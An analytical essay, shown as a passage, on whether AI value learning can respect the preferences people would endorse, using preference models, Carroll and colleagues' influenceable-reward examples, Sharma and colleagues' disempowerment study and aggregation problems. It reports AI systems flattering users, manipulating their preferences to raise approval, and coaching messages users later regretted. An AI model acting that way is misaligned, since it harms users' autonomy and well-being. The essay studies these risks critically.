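The model supposes that each reply has a score, r, for Agnes, and that she tends to choose the reply with the higher score, though not reliably. The probability that she chooses *a* over *b* is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

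P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(*a*) − r(*b*))))

If the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as *a*'s lead grows. Agnes's probability of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. The system could set r(*a*) to 1.1 and r(*b*) to 0, or r(*a*) to 101.1 and r(*b*) to 100, because only the difference affects the probability.

The scores also predict choices that Agnes has never made. Suppose reply *c* lectures her on forgiveness, and she prefers *a* to it nine times out of ten. Then *a* scores higher than *c* by ln 9, or about 2.2. Reply *b* therefore scores about 1.1 higher than *c*, and the system predicts that she would choose *b* over *c* three times out of four. In practice, developers train a neural network, the preference model, to estimate r for replies that nobody has compared, and then train the AI to produce replies with high scores. An AI that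 only maximised r would give Agnes reply *a* every time, although she prefers *b* one time in four.

The logistic formula above is a special case of Boltzmann rationality, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common model of human choice in the field. In this model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times the option's expected utility. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses what she prefers. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. The logistic formula sets β at 1.

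*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now train on examples generated from written specifications as well as on comparisons, but it says that human feedback still plays a central part.

The score summarises Agnes's choices whatever state she was in when she made them. She may have been furious with Clare, half asleep, or in a hurry to get back to the ovens, and the formula has no term for any of this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing methods absorb moods, false beliefs and biases along with preferences. Such a method might infer that a poor chess player is trying to lose. The methods generally assume that people have full information when they give feedback, but people don't.

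Something can therefore score highly without meeting either tier of Rosati's condition. A choice Agnes makes in anger is weak evidence of what she would want under idealised conditions, and nobody has asked her whether, when calm, she cares what she would want under those conditions. The score may still be a good guide in easy cases, such as a choice between two recipes for rye bread, where more information and a calmer mood probably wouldn't change the choice.

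The score also doesn't distinguish what Agnes wants for its own sake from what she wants as a means. She might choose reply *a* because she finds it soothing, or because she believes it and wants the truth. In the second case, she would stop choosing it if she learned that the system agrees with everybody. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a record of choices alone leaves these out.

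### What counts as a mistake

The system could correct the score for Agnes's mistakes, perhaps by giving less weight to choices she makes when angry. To do this, it would need information beyond her behaviour to identify which choices were mistakes.

The small example already shows the problem. Agnes's choices fit a β of 1 and a lead for *a* of 1.1, but they fit a β of 2 and a lead of 0.55 equally well. She may have a strong preference and choose carelessly, or a weaker one and choose more carefully. Her choices also fit a β of −1 and a lead of 1.1 for *b*, which would mean that she prefers to hear Clare's side and systematically chooses against her own preference. Designers normally exclude negative values of β, and reasonably so, but they don't learn to do this from her choices.

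Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general result. They model a person as a reward function R, which measures how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns her values into conduct and contains all her rationality and biases. Her policy π describes what she does in every situation. An observer who knows π perfectly has to find the planner and reward function for which p(R) = π.

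But every reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is always a planner that produces π no matter what the person values. Agnes's entire life is consistent with her caring only about collecting spoons, provided she is irrational enough about how to get them. Watching her for longer won't help, because the observer can already predict everything she does. Unless an AI assumes something about her rationality, nothing it does can rule out a loss, measured by her real values, at least half as great as the worst possible one.

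Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that three absurd accounts do very well:

- Agnes values nothing, and simply behaves as she does.
- Agnes values exactly what she does at every moment, and is perfectly rational.
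- Agnes values the opposite of what she does at every moment, and is perfectly irrational.

A short program can construct each of these from a description of her conduct. Every acceptable account must contain enough information to generate that conduct, so none can be much simpler than these. A sensible account would almost certainly be longer, because it would have to specify each of her biases in detail. Psychologists have found, for example, that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if we had a sensible account, reversing both its values and its planner would give another, about as complex, in which Agnes wants the opposite of everything we thought she wanted.

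Parts of the argument are less secure than the one-line theorem. Which programs are short depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable language. They also conjecture, rather than prove, that a sensible account is complex, and they give informal arguments for this.

People nevertheless recognise one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree about them. When a man drops his keys down a drain, nobody supposes he wanted them there. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. These are beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A designer has to build assumptions of this kind into a value learning system.

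Later research has looked for better assumptions but still needs them. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a system learn people's biases along with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that unless we assume limits on the kinds of error people make, nothing ensures that the system will learn the biases correctly. Carroll and colleagues think the task looks hard even under the favourable assumptions Shah's group made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and thinking power. That assumption makes the three absurd accounts much less likely, but someone still has to decide whether Agnes's taste for agreement is a lapse or an efficient way to get some comfort at the end of a long day.

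Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, reaches a similar point by asking what it takes to learn a value. A learner has to correct its guesses against some standard, and it doesn't learn that standard in the same way. In an example Petersen takes from Nick Bostrom, an AI's goal is to realise the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. The AI can keep improving its beliefs about what those values are, but somebody chose the goal of realising them, and the AI had that goal from the start.

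Rosati's second tier suggests a standard that isn't simply the designer's own. The designer could ask Agnes, when she is calm and has the relevant facts, which of her choices she regards as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate this proposal and doubt that it will settle the matter. People's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and in one experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky got some participants to reverse their view of what was rational by arguing with them. Ordinary optimal conditions remove some of this instability by excluding anger and drink, but even a calm person can answer differently when the order of the questions changes. If Agnes does, the designer has no single answer to build on, and the system should treat her view as uncertain.

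### Systems that change the people they learn from

So far Agnes's preferences have stayed the same while the system learned about them, but an AI that talks to her every evening may change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues model such cases with what they call a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. The AI takes a series of actions, each of which can change both the world and the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can evaluate actions the AI takes while she is in a different state. For instance, a sober man can have firm views about what a barman should serve him when he is drunk.

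Their main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he recovers if the AI then leaves him alone. In his original state, Bob assigns 10 points to each step he is left alone and −100 to each step he is shown conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he assigns −100 to each step he is left alone and 100 to each step he is shown more. Over three steps, the totals are as follows.

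| Preferences used to judge | AI always leaves Bob alone | AI always shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Those he has at each step | 30 | 100 |
| His final preferences | 30 | 300 |

The AI should leave him alone if it goes by his initial preferences and convert him if it goes by his final ones. The middle row adds up the rating he gives each step at the time, so the first exposure subtracts 100 points and the next two add 100 each. Over two steps, the same method would give 20 points for leaving him alone and 0 for converting him, so the option it favors depends on how far ahead the AI plans.

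Carroll and colleagues argue that designers already use these methods without saying so. Designers who train a recommender system to maximise clicks over time are judging it by the preferences people have at each step. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles judging by final preferences, because people evaluate a reply after it has affected them. The AI then has an incentive to win their approval by any means that works, including flattery.

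A system that judges by initial preferences will try to keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he is already one when it learns his preferences, so this approach is less safe than it looks. Carroll and colleagues also adapt a case of Parfit's about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves his initial preferences will urge him to write, and keep urging him after he has become a poet and found that he hates it.

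Bob's case shows that the weakness of simple internalism has practical consequences. Conspiracy theories pass its test because Bob cares about them once he has seen some. In a philosophical argument, the converted Bob is just a possible person who shows that the test is too easy, but an AI that judges by final preferences can *produce* him and score higher by doing so. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly objects that satisfying expressed preferences does not distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that shape what people want.

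The endorsement condition excludes the wishes Bob has after his conversion, since he presumably doesn't care about them when he is calm and clear-headed and hasn't yet seen any conspiracy theories.

A second example shows why the endorsement condition is useful. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will want once she has some energy. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same numbers as Bob's, although many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracies in Bob's case. They point out that no rule based only on the numbers can give both verdicts. The endorsement condition can, because it uses information that the numbers omit. On a good morning, Diana may well care about what she would want once she had got moving. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model to include people's preferences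 about how their preferences change, which would cover an endorsement like Diana's.

However, people can be calm and clear-headed after a change as well as before it. The converted Bob may sincerely say, after a good night's sleep, that he doesn't care what his naive former self wanted. We can answer that he is overlooking readily available information, since the evidence against his theories is easy to find. This answer isn't available for Derek, who has made no factual mistake about poetry in either state. If the earlier and later person would each endorse only their own wishes, Rosati's condition gives one result before the change and another after it.

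### Approval at the time and regret afterwards

Sharma and colleagues looked for similar effects in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic to her own values, or her actions are out of line with those values. A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for these effects. For example, an AI that calls a user's partner toxic and tells the user to leave creates potential for an inauthentic judgement, whether or not the user agrees on reflection.

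One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a second graded the rest from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, over 95 per cent of the second model's grades were within one level of a human's. The most common severe kind was potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8 per cent.

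Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that distortion had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. In many of the conversations with signs of distorted actions, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had written or coached, then came back and said things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

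They examined more than 500,000 interactions that people had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025 to find out whether users approved. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Those with signs that people's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted received a much smaller share. But where people had adopted false beliefs, the share was again above average.

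These results suggest, but don't establish, that people like being influenced in ways they later regret. Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations rather than following the same people from approval to regret. The ratings in the second group are low partly because the study used expressions of regret, among other signs, to select conversations for that group. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a less intrusive reply.

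Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them, give better evidence about causes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had interacted with a sycophantic AI were significantly less willing to repair a conflict with someone. The sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view (p < 0.001 for each), which may explain part of the effect. Yet in two of the studies, participants trusted the sycophantic AI more than the non-sycophantic one, thought its answers were better, and were more likely to say they would use it again.

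Agnes is in a similar position when she chooses between replies *a* and *b*. If she is typical, she will rate reply *a* higher, and it will make her less likely to call Clare. This is not yet evidence that she will regret her choice, since someone who becomes less willing to make peace may stay that way and be content.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would discourage replies that take over a user's judgement. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited such replies, generated 32 answers to each, and had the model choose the best from samples of increasing size. Such replies remained about as common when the model chose from larger samples. The grading was noisy and the conversations were not typical of real use, but the test gives no reason to expect that a preference model of this sort will correct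 the problem on its own.

Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, one by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues and one by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues. Neither found discernible long-term benefits to users' psychosocial health or well-being, but a lack of measurable benefit does not show that users regret their use.

None of this evidence measures endorsement under ordinary optimal conditions. A thumbs up shows that someone liked a conversation in the state she was in, and about 1 in 300 of the conversations from December showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Regret isn't automatically more reliable. A woman who regrets a message as soon as her former husband sends a cruel reply is hardly calm, and she may regret only the outcome, even though the message expressed exactly what she meant. The absence of regret is even weaker evidence, because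 most of those who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, and some thanked the AI for opening their eyes.

The data show that approval at the time is poor evidence of endorsement. Someone who says "It wasn't me" comes close to complaining that her own conduct was alien to her. But to find out how many users would endorse the influence they had approved of, researchers would have to go back to them some days later, when they were rested, show them the conversation and the facts they had lacked, and ask them whether they endorsed it.

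### Designing for endorsement

Carroll and colleagues consider two ways a system might discover what a person truly wants. It could correct her biased feedback, which requires assumptions about her mistakes, or someone could put her in a situation where her feedback is unbiased. They reject the second as unrealistic because theorists describe the ideal judge as omniscient, or nearly so. That is a fair objection to consulting a fully informed Agnes, but it doesn't apply to Rosati's second tier, because ordinary optimal conditions are attainable by definition. A designer can ask the actual Agnes, on a quiet Sunday, whose wishes she would like the system to follow.

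Sharma and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that AI systems could periodically check in with users. Agnes can't reflect on every reply, but she can answer a general question, such as whether she wants the system to agree with her when she is angry or to ask about Clare's side. The system can then follow her answer on evenings when she is too angry to give one. This is a modest idealisation, from an angry Agnes to a calm one, and she is likely to care about what she would want when calm.

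An alternative that takes less work is to have the AI predict what she would say. In a forum post called *Alignment*, Oleg Trott proposes instructing a very capable language model to do what a particular person would have wanted, after careful thought, before such AI existed. The AI couldn't raise its score by changing him, because his earlier self is the judge. One commenter objects that a model trained to predict text would produce whatever text usually follows such an instruction rather than carry out the instruction. Even if the model did carry it out, the person might have changed his mind since, for good reasons, and his earlier self would still decide, without anyone having asked him whether he cared about the predicted wish.

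A system could instead show Agnes what it has inferred about her, and how. It might tell her that she seems to care more about being in the right than about making up with Clare, based on forty choices, nearly all made after ten at night. Agnes may deny the conclusion. She may also object to the evidence because she is always tired and cross at that hour. Her objection would give the system an assumption about her mistakes that it could not have got from her behaviour. Showing her the inference also tests the particular reading of the endorsement condition, on which she must welcome the specific wish and not just trust the procedure that inferred it.

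The risk is that the display will change what it describes. *Constructive Alignment* stresses that people form preferences while interacting with a system, and Agnes might start to think of herself as proud because a machine described her that way. It would help to show her several interpretations that fit her choices equally well, so that she could see that the choices alone don't settle which one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that there will always be more such interpretations to show her.

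She should also be able to revise her answers, or the system will hold her to preferences she has outgrown. But not every change of mind deserves the same weight. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells an AI to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food for the sake of her health, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. A system that always follows the latest request would order the burger, while one that treats commitments as binding would refuse. Applying Rosati's condition means considering the state Alice is in when she changes her mind. If she is hungry and it is midnight, the system could reasonably remind her of what she said before. If she has thought about it for a month and decided that the diet was making her miserable, the old instruction should lapse. Being able to revise his answers isn't enough to protect Bob, who will confirm his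 new preferences each time the system asks.

Designers could also ask people after a month or a year whether they are glad of the system's influence. This would catch much of the regret that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings miss. But designers should use the answers to check the system, not to train it. An AI that learned to maximise later approval would be judging by final preferences, and it could succeed by making people easy to please. Petersen describes a similar danger within the AI itself, which he calls "thinkful wishing". Like the fox who decides that he never wanted the grapes, a system that can revise its own values may drift towards ones that are easier to satisfy.

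Later approval means more if the person also approved beforehand. Before a long course of coaching, the system could describe how the coaching tends to change people and ask Agnes whether she cares about what she would want afterwards. Carroll and colleagues consider a much stricter rule, under which the AI may act only if every self the person could become would find the result at least as good as inaction. The rule protects Bob, but it also forbids the trainer to nudge Diana, because her tired self objects. If only calm and clear-headed selves had a veto, the trainer could go ahead. That change would not settle Derek's case, because his earlier and later selves disagree even when calm. The system would do best to tell him what tends to become of people with his ambition and leave the decision to him.

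These designs are all meant to find out what a person wants and whether she stands by it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that designers rely too heavily on preferences, because preferences change and vary with context. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards for a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. On this approach, the system might ask Agnes about Clare's side of the quarrel because a good assistant doesn't exploit a person's anger, whatever it has learned from her choices.

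Standards that other people have negotiated protect a person even when nobody can work out what is good for her. But the question of endorsement remains, because some of those standards may mean nothing to Agnes, and they will often permit several quite different ways of helping her. Medicine combines shared standards with attention to what each patient wants. Professional rules forbid a surgeon to deceive or pressure his patients, whatever they prefer, but within those rules he still has to ask each patient whether she wants the operation.

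## Whether the condition can hold for a population

An AI system that sets rules for a whole society has to give many people the same rules, whereas a surgeon can offer each patient a different operation. The question of whether the population would endorse what the system does has three possible meanings.

On the individual reading, Rosati's condition holds for a population if each member meets it with respect to her own good, and the idealised conditions C may differ from one member to the next. On the common-procedure reading, it holds if every member endorses the same C. On the group reading, it holds if the group has a good and attitudes of its own, and those attitudes satisfy the two clauses.

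A population could meet the condition on the individual reading without meeting it on the common-procedure reading, just as everyone in a village may trust some doctor without all trusting the same one. Rosati needs only the individual reading, since she allows that there may be no single set of conditions that is right for everybody.

### Which reading the arguments support

Rosati's arguments don't prove internalism, but any support they give is for the individual reading. If Ada's good must fit her, it would be odd to require that it also depend on conditions that her neighbour Bernard trusts. People differ in whose judgement they trust, so the idea of fit is a reason to let C vary from person to person.

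The argument from autonomy concerns a person who guides her life by her own judgement. A village can govern itself too, through meetings and votes, and this gives its members a reason to want a say in its rules. But a villager who loses a vote has to live by her neighbours' judgement, so she isn't governing herself in Rosati's sense.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" doesn't carry over from individuals to a group either. Each of three guests can take the last slice of cake, but they can't all take it. Similarly, each villager may be able to endorse some procedure for idealising her wishes even if the villagers can't all endorse the same one.

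Rosati's argument about justification comes closest to supporting a shared procedure. People who have to live under a rule can fairly demand a justification that each of them could accept. But they are asking what gives anyone the right to impose the rule, and there could be a satisfactory answer even if the rule did nothing for their own good.

A further difficulty for the group reading is that it isn't clear groups have a good at all. A choir is doing well if it has plenty of tenors and some money in the bank, but this sounds more like a bicycle being in good condition than a person being well off. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a well-organised group can have its own beliefs and aims. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that anything is good for the group in itself, since Rosati's condition is necessary but not sufficient.

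### Two majorities and one villager

Ada, Bernard and Dilys live in a village where an AI helps the council with its plans. The AI is considering a shared supper in the hall every Friday. If Ada were fully informed and reasoned faultlessly, she would want her actual self to take part in the supper for its own sake, and when she is calm and clear-headed she cares about what she would want under those conditions. Bernard would also want this for his actual self under those conditions, but when he is calm he doesn't care what he would want for himself if he were fully informed. Dilys does care what she would want under those conditions, but she would want to spend her Fridays alone.

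| | Would want X under C | Endorses C | Meets both tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Bernard | yes | no | no |
| Dilys | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Two of the three villagers would want the supper under C, and two endorse C, but the supper passes both tests only for Ada. A council that looked only at these majorities might think it passes both for most villagers.

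The gap can be larger in a larger population. If a proportion *p* would want X under C and a proportion *q* endorses C, the proportion who meet both tiers may be as low as *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). If both proportions are 51 per cent, for example, as few as 2 per cent may meet both tiers. To be sure from the two totals alone that at least half the population meets both, the council would need *p* and *q* to add up to at least 150 per cent, such as 75 per cent each. Otherwise it has to ask the same people both questions and count those who meet both tiers.

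The table has the same structure as what List and Pettit call the discursive dilemma. In the usual example, three judges must hold a defendant liable if and only if he had a valid contract and did what it prohibits. One judge believes both things. Another believes the contract was valid but that he kept to it, and the third believes he did what it prohibits but that it was invalid. A majority believes the contract was valid and a majority believes he did what it prohibits, but a majority also believes he isn't liable. The court cannot follow the majority on all three points without contradicting itself. In 2002 List and Pettit proved more generally that no method that treats all the judges alike and all the propositions alike can turn every possible combination of their judgements into a complete and consistent set.

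If the village has attitudes of its own, it faces the same choice as the court. It would conclude that the supper meets Rosati's condition if it voted on each tier separately, and that the supper doesn't if it voted on the final column. But the judges disagree about one defendant, whereas the villagers need not disagree about anything. Each villager's answers are about their own good, so all three could accept every line of the table, and on the individual reading they have nothing to vote on. The supper might still be good for Bernard or Dilys if other conditions satisfied both clauses in their case, but their neighbours' answers can't make it good for them.

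In practice, the AI could open the hall on Fridays and let people come or stay away. This wouldn't work for things the villagers have to share, such as the route of a road.

### Voting on procedures

Suppose the council decides that the AI must use one procedure to work out what everybody would want. It can give people full information (Information), imagine them living for fifty years in one another's company (Company), or imagine them thinking for a quiet week with the facts already to hand (Reflection). The villagers rank these as follows:

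- Ada: Information, Company, Reflection.
- Bernard: Company, Reflection, Information.
- Dilys: Reflection, Information, Company.

Ada and Dilys prefer Information to Company. Ada and Bernard prefer Company to Reflection. Bernard and Dilys prefer Reflection to Information. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and whoever chooses the order of the votes can decide the result. If the council first votes between Information and Company and then puts the winner against Reflection, Reflection wins. If it starts with Company and Reflection, Information wins.

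The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that this isn't just a defect of majority voting. He asked for a rule that would turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a complete and consistent ranking for the group. The rule should satisfy three conditions:

1. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
2. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
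3. No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all this for a finite group of two or more people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) counts such results among the formidable obstacles to aligning AI by adding up people's preferences.

The theorem implies that the council can't adopt a rule that has all these virtues and works whatever the villagers' rankings are. It doesn't imply that their rankings will conflict in this way. If all three put Reflection first, there would be no difficulty. The theorem also applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so a rule that also measured how strongly people felt, on a scale common to all of them, could avoid it. It doesn't affect the individual reading, which doesn't require a group ranking.

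Even a way around Arrow's theorem would not produce a procedure that everyone endorses. Suppose each villager cares about what she would want under the two procedures she ranks highest, and not at all about what she would want under the third. Then each procedure is endorsed by only two of the three villagers. The endorsement condition can be met for each villager separately, but no single procedure meets it for all of them, and no voting rule can change that.

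### When extrapolated wishes disagree

Coherent extrapolated volition relies on agreement among people's extrapolated wishes. Yudkowsky says that these wishes cohere to the extent that many people strongly agree, their individual wishes are clear and predictable, and nobody strongly disagrees. An agreement counts for more when people feel more strongly about it or have a more settled philosophy behind it. This is not a simple majority vote, so a slight, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might fail against a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent.

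Because this proposal takes account of how strong people's wishes are, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But somebody then has to compare the strength of Ada's wish with that of Bernard's, and Yudkowsky gives no scale for this. Giving weight to a settled philosophy also favours people who never doubt themselves over those who can see both sides, unless the extrapolation first makes the dogmatic less certain.

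Yudkowsky gives some reasons to expect agreement. Many disagreements depend on mistakes of fact. If Bernard opposes the supper only because he wrongly thinks it will raise his taxes, he will stop opposing it once he knows better, and he would presumably endorse that correction. Yudkowsky also points out that the wishes of two communities that hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. This may be a good reason to expect an extrapolated humanity to be kind, but the AI can't learn from it what is good for Bernard. Gandhi's wish that Bernard should flourish doesn't specify what flourishing would be for him, and both of Rosati's clauses concern Bernard's own attitudes.

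If the wishes still conflict, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open where the future depends on decisions people have not yet made, rather than force agreement. The AI may have to conclude that there is nothing humanity wants. He would, however, allow a limited search for agreement. The AI could extrapolate people further, until their medium-distance wishes agreed and their more distant selves had no objection. If this failed, it could try the calculation in a different order, and if that failed too, it should give up.

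This search could easily work against endorsement. Suppose Ada and Dilys disagree about the supper when the AI extrapolates each of them by one year, but agree when it extrapolates them by fifty. The search would then use the fifty-year versions. But Agnes, the baker, endorsed the early changes in her extrapolation and rejected the late ones. If Ada and Dilys are like her, the AI will find agreement only between versions of them whose wishes neither woman cares about.

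### What becomes of a dissenter

Even a person's extrapolated self may be in the minority. Yudkowsky imagines that, when extrapolated, 80 per cent of humanity turn out to be selfish and 20 per cent care about fairness. The 80 per cent might vote to disenfranchise the others, or to make sure that they grew up selfish too. He calls this a real possibility and refuses to rule it out in advance. The programmers could rule it out only by writing in a list of rights, and he thinks that if he wrote down ten, at least three would be wrong. He guesses that the system people chose to replace the first one would include a bill of rights. Until then, the Last Judge's power to refuse the outcome protects the dissenters.

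One of Yudkowsky's correspondents was uneasy about this because he wanted his belief in individual rights to have power only over the people who held it. Yudkowsky considers giving each individual her own extrapolated wish and concedes that this might be a good place to end up. He rejects it as a starting point because people could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back. This is a sound reason for caution if the collective would let individuals go whenever that was right, but the selfish 80 per cent in his example would not want to let them go.

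He also remarks that it would be silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition. That doesn't help when a dissenter's extrapolated self agrees with her, and Yudkowsky admits that his own might disagree with humanity's. She then wouldn't want the outcome for herself even under the AI's own idealised conditions, so it fails Rosati's first clause under those conditions. Even if the procedure treated her fairly, that doesn't make the outcome good for her. Yudkowsky warns that a solution acceptable to the statistical aggregate of humankind may not match the best decision of any individual.

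Still, CEV could satisfy the individual reading if people agreed that each of them should live in her own way. Yudkowsky expects them to want only a few background rules, which suggests such an outcome. Ada could then go to the supper while Dilys stayed at home, and the AI wouldn't need to decide whether the supper was good for people in general.

### Agreement that comes from changing people

CEV extrapolates people as if they had "grown up farther together", which can produce agreement in two different ways. People can tell one another things they didn't know and point out each other's mistakes, or they can simply become more alike.

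Suppose Bernard dislikes eating with other people. After fifty simulated years of eating with Ada, he loves it, and the AI records that the two of them agree. Perhaps Ada showed him that he had been shy and had mistaken his shyness for a love of solitude. The actual Bernard might be glad to learn that, and might then care about what the sociable Bernard would want for him. Or perhaps he came to like shared meals because everybody else did and there was nothing else to do. His extrapolated wishes agree with Ada's equally well in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the AI would have to describe the change to the actual Bernard and ask him what he thinks of it.

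Bernard can reasonably ask why the wishes he would acquire in fifty imaginary years should take precedence over the ones he has now. His present wishes also came from the company he grew up in, as everyone's do, and we don't disown our wishes for that reason. The difference is that his present wishes are already his own. The result also depends on which company we imagine. If Bernard grew up among people who loved solitude, Ada might be the one who changed.

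### Those who cannot endorse anything yet

No procedure can have everyone's endorsement, since newborn babies cannot endorse anything. On the individual reading, Rosati can restrict her condition to persons. The common-procedure reading could likewise require endorsement only from people able to give it, but another principle would then have to protect everyone else. A parent who endorses a procedure on her baby's behalf expresses her own attitude to it, not the baby's.

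The individual reading can largely accommodate people who don't exist yet. A woman born in 2150 will have attitudes of her own, and what is good for her can depend on what she would want under conditions that she would endorse, although we can't ask her. Yudkowsky would begin with the wishes of people alive now, which include wishes about their descendants. Gabriel notes that such concern is likely to weaken for more distant descendants. He thinks it better to start from the idea that future people matter in their own right.

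We also risk manufacturing their endorsement. An AI that influenced the woman's upbringing could influence which procedures she came to trust, and she might then sincerely endorse whatever it was already doing. Her approval would count for more if she had grown up knowing people who disapproved, and if she could still change the arrangement. Yudkowsky wants to allow for moral growth, but he also speculates that the first system people choose might impose a bill of rights on every later one, even if humanity changed its mind. His reason is that we might rather destroy ourselves than allow certain horrors. That may justify binding our descendants, but it doesn't show that they would endorse being bound.

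Births and deaths also prevent a population's endorsement from being permanent. Even if every adult in the village endorsed Reflection today, within twenty years there would be adults who had never considered it. Gabriel therefore wants principles for AI to be stable, meaning that people go on affirming them after seeing them in practice. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices.

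### Principles people can accept for different reasons

Designers may do better not to look for what everyone would want. The political philosopher John Rawls thought that reasonable people will always disagree about how to live, even after considering argument and evidence. Gabriel applies this to AI. In his view, the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for people who hold different values, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He considers three ways of doing this.

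One approach is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example. Some people support them because they think life is sacred, and others because they think protecting rights promotes welfare. Agreement is widest about what nobody may do to anyone else, and much narrower about what people are owed. Apparent agreement can also be superficial. Gabriel reports a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, such as fairness and privacy, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and how to apply them.

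Another way is to ask what principles people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. The veil is also an idealisation, so a form of Rosati's question applies here too. Bernard may not care what he would accept if he didn't know his own beliefs, just as he doesn't care what he would want if he were fully informed.

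The remaining way relies on actual discussion and voting. Gabriel argues that a democratic process can show both that people have actively endorsed certain principles and that the principles are justified. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a later work, also favours principles that come from a fair social process and have active endorsement. It adds that averaging the preferences of the people who rate AI answers may hide the variation among them behind the majority's view.

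All of this concerns legitimacy, which is whether those who use power over people are entitled to use it in that way. Legitimacy is different from well-being. Suppose the village votes fairly to spend some of its taxes on the Friday supper. Bernard accepts the principle that majorities may spend taxes on such things, and he pays without complaint. The supper is then legitimate, and Bernard endorses it, but it may do him no good. Conversely, an operation might do a patient good, but it would not be legitimate to force it on him if he refused. The two also differ in what a person has to endorse. Rosati's second tier requires Bernard to care about what he would want for himself under C, while he can endorse a political principle thinking only of what he owes to others.

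Legitimacy doesn't make well-being irrelevant. Gabriel treats not acting against human interests as a rough limit on what AI may do, and to apply that limit to Bernard, the AI needs some idea of what is good for him. Rosati's condition is better used to apply this limit than to choose the principles themselves. The villagers can then agree on a common rule against harming people even if they disagree about C, because the AI can apply the rule to each of them using the conditions that person endorses.

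### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to combine people's values without averaging them. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about an abortion she is considering, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used.

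A chatbot built on GPT-4 then asked the participant what an AI should consider in its answer. To get past slogans, it asked about choices the participant had made and what he or she had paid attention to when making them. From the conversation it wrote a "values card", a short list of things the person attends to because they matter in themselves. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card.

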